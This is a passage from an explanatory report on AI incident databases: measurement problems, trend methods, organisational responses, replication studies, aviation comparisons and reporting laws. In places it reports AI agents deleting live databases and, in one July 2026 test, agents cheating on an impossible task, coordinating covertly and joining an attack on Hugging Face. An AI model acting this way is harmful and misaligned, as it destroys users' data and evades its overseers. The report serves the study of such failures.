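| 10%, then 20% | 2,000, then 1,500 | 200, then 75 | Down 63% |
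| 10%, then 5% | 2,000, then 6,000 | 200, then 300 | Up 50% |

The share of incidents that get reported could rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, points out that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while routine use may make each incident less newsworthy. The paper combines several sources into an index and finds that incidents have grown more slowly than use. It argues that some flaws in its data make this improvement look smaller than it was, but growing under-reporting would make it look larger.

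*The Watchtower Imperative* takes the rising counts as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make it safe. That may be true, but the counts would also rise if each use had become safer but the number of uses had grown even faster.

The OECD measures AI incidents as a share of all AI news. Its monitor's website says this share has fallen, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the monitor, describes it as stable. The share depends on the amount of AI news, not on how much AI is used, so it falls if companies announce more products, even if AI systems are no safer.

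A better denominator is hard to find. Use is measured in miles for a car, conversations for a chatbot and applications for a hiring tool, and these can't sensibly be added together. Booth also notes that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. For those incidents, researchers would not know which system's use to count, even with full usage figures from every company.

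### A method for separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to deal with these problems that borrows from epidemiology. An analyst first writes a narrow question with four parts, abbreviated as SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted and the timeframe.

To take an invented example, the question for a hiring tool might be, "Among applicants over 40 (subject) whose applications go through automated screening (opportunity), how many does the software wrongly reject (risk event) per year (timeframe)?" The format is useful because it makes clear that an answer needs both the number of screened applications and the number of wrongful rejections, and the public usually has neither.

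The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. Mengesha and colleagues rank the possible evidence in four tiers:

1. direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports
2. an estimate that combines several partial sources
3. a plausible range from experts
4. no estimate, if the experts disagree or their range covers more than a factor of 100

The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence the result deserves. The directions of the two trends then determine which of four trajectories applies.

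| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Use is rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Use is falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain, the question is unclassifiable. The system in the example above, with 200 and then 300 incidents, would count as mitigating if reporting had stayed constant. That label could easily mislead, because total harm can still be large and growing, as Mengesha and colleagues warn. The label also doesn't show why the rate fell. Safeguards may have improved, or new users may be using the system for safer things.

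A source can be too incomplete to estimate the total number of failures but still show how that number changed. If it misses 90% of cases in both years, dividing one year's count by the other's still gives the correct ratio. The ratio will be wrong if the source gets better or worse at finding cases.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study is about people in the United States who talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025.

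The estimates from the incident databases were very unstable. In the AIID, a language model found two matching records for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, which it estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost the whole increase in cases came from two composite records, which describe a general pattern instead of a single event. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI figure doesn't measure harmful replies, because a user who shows such signs may get a good answer.

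Matches in the OECD's monitor appeared to jump from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite records, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They therefore built an estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this percentage to all major chatbots gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests of its models, the researchers estimated that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million conversations with an undesirable reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

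Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per relevant conversation fell to a little under 60% of its earlier level. Allowing for uncertainty in all four estimates, the researchers gave a 59% weight to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating".

An improvement is plausible, but the totals are not very reliable. OpenAI measured the percentages on challenging conversations, and chatbots probably handled ordinary ones better. The entire improvement also comes from changes to one company's models after July 2025. The researchers assumed that other chatbots behaved similarly, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, so an average across all users could hide a worsening problem in that age group.

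### Driverless cars, scams and wrongful arrests

Driverless cars provide firmer evidence because American companies must report certain crashes. The national regulator recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most involving property damage rather than injury. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell by about 42%.

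The mileage for 2025 is uncertain. The researchers scaled up from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the total, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, still below the 2024 rate of 9.4.

There isn't enough data to tell whether deepfake investment scams are becoming more common. Complaints to the FBI about all kinds of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to about 73,000 in 2025, but only the 2025 report had a section on AI. Nobody knows how many people saw a fake video and ignored it. The trend in wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition is also unknown, because local police forces don't publish how often they search for faces.

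Fraud is therefore the main source of growth in the AIID, and researchers can't tell whether each attempt is becoming more harmful. The rate per attempt may not be the most important figure for victims and banks, because if scammers send ten times as many fakes, there can be many more victims even if a smaller share of people fall for them.

Demand for confident statements is still strong. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" for the claim that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues want expert panels to make these judgements by placing each type of incident in one of six phases, which range from no known cases to rare and under control. They tried using statistical models to assign the phases but found the models inadequate without expert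 judgement.

### What the press misses

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps that must happen before an event enters a database: someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and the people who run the database must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the cases that reached each step passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database (0.5⁶).

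A chatbot's racist post passes most of these filters within hours because anyone can see it and take a screenshot. A biased ranking often fails at the first or second because a rejected applicant seldom learns the reason or whether software was involved. No individual applicant could have noticed the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found in the recommendations of pymetrics, and they found it only because they had records of about 4 million applications.

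The fall in discrimination reports in 2025 is weak evidence that selection tools became fairer. Journalists may have shifted their coverage to deepfakes. The US government also retreated from disparate impact cases that April, which may have left fewer official investigations to write about.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of harm to children, shows how strongly press coverage shapes the record. It coded 1,331 incidents involving minors, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The most common specific harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79.

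Those numbers don't mean that sexualisation harms four times as many children as compulsive use. A fake nude picture that circulates at a school is an event with a date, a victim and often a police investigation, whereas a child may gradually come to depend on a chatbot without anything happening that a journalist could report. Jiao and colleagues themselves list dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that public reports are likely to miss.

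Only three of the 1,331 incidents in the data were coded as large-scale discrimination. This is partly because each incident received just one code for its wider effect on society, even if it had several. Some discrimination may also go unreported, since schools and public services use software to score children, and families are unlikely to find out if a score was unfair.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' financial disclosures, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. The Kosovo records show how much local reporting can go unnoticed until an editor looks for it.

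### Errors in the records

Some existing records are wrong. The AI Incident Database wrongly dated the St George's case to 5 March 1998, exactly ten years after the *British Medical Journal* published *A Blot on the Profession*, so somebody probably mistyped the year. The error was still on the incident's page and the database's *St George's Hospital Medical School* page in December 2026.

Changing the year to 1988 would only partly correct the record, because that is the date of an article about the harm, and the program had caused the harm before then.

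The St George's error doesn't affect the recent trend, and Stanford HAI's chart starts in 2012 anyway. But dating incidents by publication date, as the AIID did with the Wikipedia bots, can affect such charts. At least three records in the summer 2026 batch have no date, and another is dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder.

Mistakes like these are probably too rare to explain a rise from 149 incidents to 362, but they matter more for uncommon types of incident. If a database lists two cases of one type in one year and three in the next, a single wrong date can turn a rise into a fall.

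## Do organisations learn from past failures?

Developers correct particular faults, and newer models avoid some mistakes that older ones made. But a fix at one company often doesn't reach others, and public reports rarely contain enough detail to show what needs fixing.

### What organisations do after an incident

*When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a study first released in March 2026, covers the responses described in 9,705 news articles, each representing one entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository or the OECD's monitor. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list what people and organisations did after each incident, then give the entry up to five of 32 labels.

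The labels belong to eight categories. Four come from an earlier MIT taxonomy of precautions: governance, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency. The researchers added four more because the MIT taxonomy had no separate categories for much of what the articles described. The added categories are restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial.

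The model found no response in 2,803 articles (29%). Some of those articles did not describe an AI incident, so the 29% is not the share of organisations that did nothing. The table covers the 6,893 entries the model classified, and gives ranges because the shares differ between the three collections.

| Reported response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigating the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
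| Reporting the incident | 29.2–42.1% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Legal and regulatory action mostly consists of courts, police or regulators acting against the organisation, which does not show that the organisation has learned. Less often, the system itself is restricted. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed publicly reported chatbot failures and found that 69% led to no operational change, 19% to a patch and 12% to a complete shutdown.

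Press coverage distorts these figures. Journalists hear about lawsuits and withdrawals, but companies rarely announce that they have retrained a model or changed an internal rule. Journalists also seldom write about a company that stays silent, so avoidance is probably more common than the table suggests. The March 2026 study also used only the first article linked to each entry, so it can miss later events.

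This study counts a promise the same as an action, so an article about the safeguards xAI promised in May 2025 could receive several labels, even though Grok's worst failure followed in July. The technology news site CNET corrected more than half of its AI-written stories and told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to generate articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

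### Repeated causes and repeated symptoms

After withdrawing Tay in 2016, Microsoft said that it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that it would bring the bot back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Other chatbots have since posted abuse, but that alone doesn't show that their makers ignored Tay. The same abusive output, such as praise for Hitler, can have different causes in two chatbots, and a fix for one may do nothing for the other.

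The table compares some of the failures described earlier. The judgements about causes are interpretations, and some rest on incomplete evidence.

| Earlier failure | Later failure | Shared symptom | Shared cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Grok, August 2026 | Offensive posts | Yes: users supplied words and the bot repeated them |
| Tay, 2016 | Grok, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler | Partly: users goaded both, but xAI's instructions also mattered |
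| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2023 | Hostile messages | Probably not: long conversations played a large part |
| St George's program | Amazon's recruiting tool | Lower scores for women | Probably: developers built both from past applications |
| St George's program | American health-care tool | Racial disadvantage | No: the health-care tool predicted the wrong quantity |

The clearest repeated cause is that users could get both Tay and, in August 2026, Grok to repeat their words. The "repeat after me" trick was widely known, so xAI didn't need Microsoft's internal records to test Grok for it.

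xAI also had trouble learning from its own failures. The remedies it promised in May 2025 concentrated on the system prompt, but by its own account, old instructions reached Grok through other code that July.

Penalties don't reliably stop a failure from recurring elsewhere. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* describes later examples in Utah and in California, where a court ordered two law firms to pay $31,000. Each time, lawyers filed a document without checking that the cases it cited existed. Better software helps only partly. The study cites tests in which specialist AI research tools from two major legal publishers still gave invented or false answers to more than 17% of queries.

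Data loss caused by coding agents first drew wide attention at Replit, which then separated development databases from live ones. That change did not protect users of other products. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, later ran a command that removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, according to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), by Wang, Alam and colleagues. The immediate errors differed, but both agents had enough access to destroy a live system.

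### The lessons of St George's

The St George's case suggested that staff should know what a selection program contains and that somebody should monitor its results by group. Neither precaution requires knowing the cause of a bias in advance. Monitoring would probably have exposed the health-care tool's bias too, although that bias arose differently.

An organisation can't read a modern model's rules the way staff at St George's could have read their program's, so it depends on tests and the developer's documentation. Developers commonly publish this documentation in a model card, which describes the model's uses and limitations.

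Many model cards contain little about risk. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* examined 461,181 cards that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in July 2024. Only 64,116, or 14%, had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. About 85% of those 64,116 sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer had left the template's standard request for information unanswered.

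The researchers then compared the risks that developers did name with 869 incidents in the AIID.

| Type | Share of risks that developers named | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| Safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers' concern about bias and technical errors seems justified, since these account for about half of the recorded harms. The largest gap between developers' concerns and recorded harms is in malicious use. The model card for one text-to-video model includes the warning that it "outputs realistic faces", which suggests a risk of fraud but gives readers little help in preventing it.

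The comparison is between a collection of model cards and a collection of incidents, and it doesn't match each model to the harm it caused. Many of the cards describe models that may never have been involved in an incident, and the AIID's share of malicious use depends on what journalists report. A developer can also warn about bias in a model card and still release the biased model without taking precautions.

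Monitoring by group is more common than it was in the 1980s but still far from routine, even though New York City now requires bias audits of hiring tools. Many applicants don't state their race, as the pymetrics records showed. Having the data isn't enough either. The hospital that used the health-care tool had the data, but outside researchers made the comparison.

European companies have sometimes worried that privacy law prevents them from using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to allow such use for more systems and models, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards such as access controls and prompt deletion. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment does not require anyone to look for bias.

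### Would today's safeguards have stopped old failures?

Researchers can test whether developers have learned from a failure by recreating it. Le Jeune and colleagues collected 68 real conversations in which chatbots misbehaved, including one where Tay denied the Holocaust. They ran these through ten moderation systems, programs that flag unsafe text. They also wrote a harmless version of each conversation to see how often the systems raised false alarms.

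The systems flagged between 7 and 52 of the 68 harmful conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only eight but raised no false alarms. LLM Guard caught 52 but also flagged 35 of the harmless versions, so a company using it would have had to block or check many acceptable replies. Microsoft's Azure tools did better on balance, with 33 correct flags and one false alarm.

More than a third of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed involved false information, which a filter for toxic language can't check, so these results don't show that filters would miss most hate speech. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to act as moderator, it caught 61 conversations and raised five false alarms. That test favoured GPT-4o, because its instructions listed categories drawn from the same incidents and it had written first drafts of the harmless versions. The systems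 date from early 2025 or before, so newer filters may perform better.

Wang and colleagues built a more demanding test for AI agents. They created 108 offline simulations covering 96 of 253 reported incidents. Each simulation normally had a matched control with the same task but without the hazard blamed in the report. In the simulation of the Replit deletion, for instance, the agent has to fix a bug, and the project's automatic tests wipe whatever database they use. The tests use the live database in one version and a temporary one in the control. If agents destroy live data only in the first version, the tests' use of the live database is a cause of the loss.

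The researchers tested five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. In the Replit simulation, they wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, and never in the control.

Some results also suggested improvement. The five models avoided the harm in 51 of the simulations, but older or weaker models reproduced it in 23 of those 51 with the same set-up. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 simulations it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set. The comparison leaves out another 30 simulations in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

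Wang and colleagues tested two commercial coding products on ten simulations of destructive actions, and both caused harm in only one. In that simulation, the files were placeholders for real copies stored online. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. In the Replit simulation, both products asked for permission before making changes.

Further tests suggest that some mistakes persist because repeating a rule often fails to prevent them. In simulations where a model had repeatedly caused harm, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message restated the rule. A note describing the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests delete the live database", worked much better. It reduced harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the other models still caused harm in as many as 62% of sessions.

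An incident report that identifies the shared database is therefore more useful to developers than one that records only that an agent ignored an instruction.

The simulations can't prove what happened in the original incidents, because the researchers had to fill gaps in the reports and used recent models instead of the original ones. Twelve simulations never reproduced the harm, mostly because the reports left out what had happened before the agent's harmful action. Public reports seldom include the model's version, its system prompt or the earlier conversation.

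### What aviation and cybersecurity do differently

The aviation industry gets much of its information about failures from near misses and flight recorders. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States confidentially report problems that did not end in an accident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system of this kind. If an AI company notices that an agent almost deleted a customer's files, other companies are unlikely to hear about it.

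After a plane crash, investigators can recover the flight recorders. In the United States, these investigators work for an agency independent of both the airline and the aviation regulator. Independent checking would be useful in AI because early accounts are often wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 incident records after consulting more detailed sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

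Outside investigations of AI failures are rare, but one followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of AI agents in supposedly isolated environments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read the agents' messages and transcripts. It found that agents with an impossible task had looked for a way to cheat and had noticed other agents through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Without the messages and transcripts, outsiders could have seen that someone had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but probably not how the agents came to cooperate.

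Cybersecurity also has shared identifiers for software flaws, which companies can use to check whether they have fixed a particular flaw. Kumar and colleagues follow this model in their Agent Incident Registry, where each identifier is permanent and never reassigned. But the identifier only refers to a record in that registry. The AIID and the OECD each give the same event their own number, so they would still have to agree on a shared identifier.

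The comparison with these industries has limits. AI failures can be harder to notice than plane crashes. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software was involved. Aviation's near-miss system also relies on trained professionals who can recognise a dangerous situation, and automated monitoring can't fully replace them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

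Software flaws are also easier to reproduce than AI failures. An attack on a particular version of a program usually works the same way each time, so a company can test a fix by repeating the attack. An AI agent may delete a database in one session and ask for permission in the next, so a single successful test is weak evidence that the developer has fixed the problem.

Not everyone involved in AI harm wants to prevent it, also unlike in aviation. Pilots want to avoid crashes, but a fraudster who uses a voice-cloning tool won't report the theft. Even an excellent voluntary reporting system would miss many cases of misuse unless victims, banks and police contributed.

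More reports wouldn't necessarily produce reliable trends, either. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says its voluntary reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur. Compulsory reports have a different bias. One public database of data breaches carries a warning that its contents are skewed towards organisations legally required to disclose breaches.

### Who must report an AI incident?

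Three recent laws require some companies to report AI incidents to public authorities. The EU's AI Act sets one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply only to developers of frontier models, meaning the largest and most advanced ones.

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | When it applies |
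|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and sometimes organisations that use them | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | In practice, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
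| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as defined in California | 72 hours, according to the governor's announcement in December 2025 | From 2027 |

It is unclear when Article 73 of the Act applies to high-risk systems. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original date, 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's requirements for these systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the delay may not apply to it.

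But the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, Article 73 covers few or no systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the reporting duty starts on the later dates. The 2027 date covers uses such as hiring and education, and the 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. So as of December 2026, providers probably don't yet have to report a biased hiring tool under Article 73.

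Once the duty applies, providers will normally report to a national authority, but reports on some systems, including those built into very large online platforms, will go to the EU's AI Office. If an organisation using a system can't reach the provider within 24 hours, it must make the report itself, according to the law firm Freshfields. National authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures, and must tell the Commission about every serious incident.

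None of the laws requires authorities to publish individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under the two EU duties go to different bodies, and that no one is required to combine them. California's emergency services office must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027. These summaries may reveal broad patterns, but another developer would need more detail to check its own system for a reported fault.

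### Which failures would the laws cover?

These laws would cover few of the recorded failures. The table applies them to invented cases that resemble some of those failures, assuming every duty is already in force. The entries are interpretations, since regulators and courts have had little chance to settle borderline cases.

| Failure | EU high-risk duty | EU general-purpose model duty | SB 53 and RAISE |
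|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model rejects many people because of their ethnicity | Yes, if the breach of rights is serious enough | Unlikely, unless such a model caused it | No |
| A chatbot praises Hitler on a social network | Unlikely, since most chatbots aren't high-risk | Possibly, if the posts breach fundamental rights law | No |
| A coding agent deletes a company's live database | Unlikely, since most coding agents aren't high-risk | Possibly, if the damage to property is serious | No, unless it meets a much higher threshold |
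| Simple trading programs cause a brief market crash | No | No | No |

The California and New York laws set a very high threshold for a critical safety incident. The term includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. It also includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control of a model, but only if this causes death or injury. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify, because it seems to have caused neither.

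Unfair rankings have the best legal coverage on paper, because the EU's AI Act lists hiring and education among its high-risk uses. But a program with handwritten rules, like the one at St George's, could fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The Act also exempts many older systems. According to Orrick, a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline must meet the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

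A reporting duty also depends on someone noticing the harm. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the results. A provider that never compares outcomes by group may miss harms that it should report.
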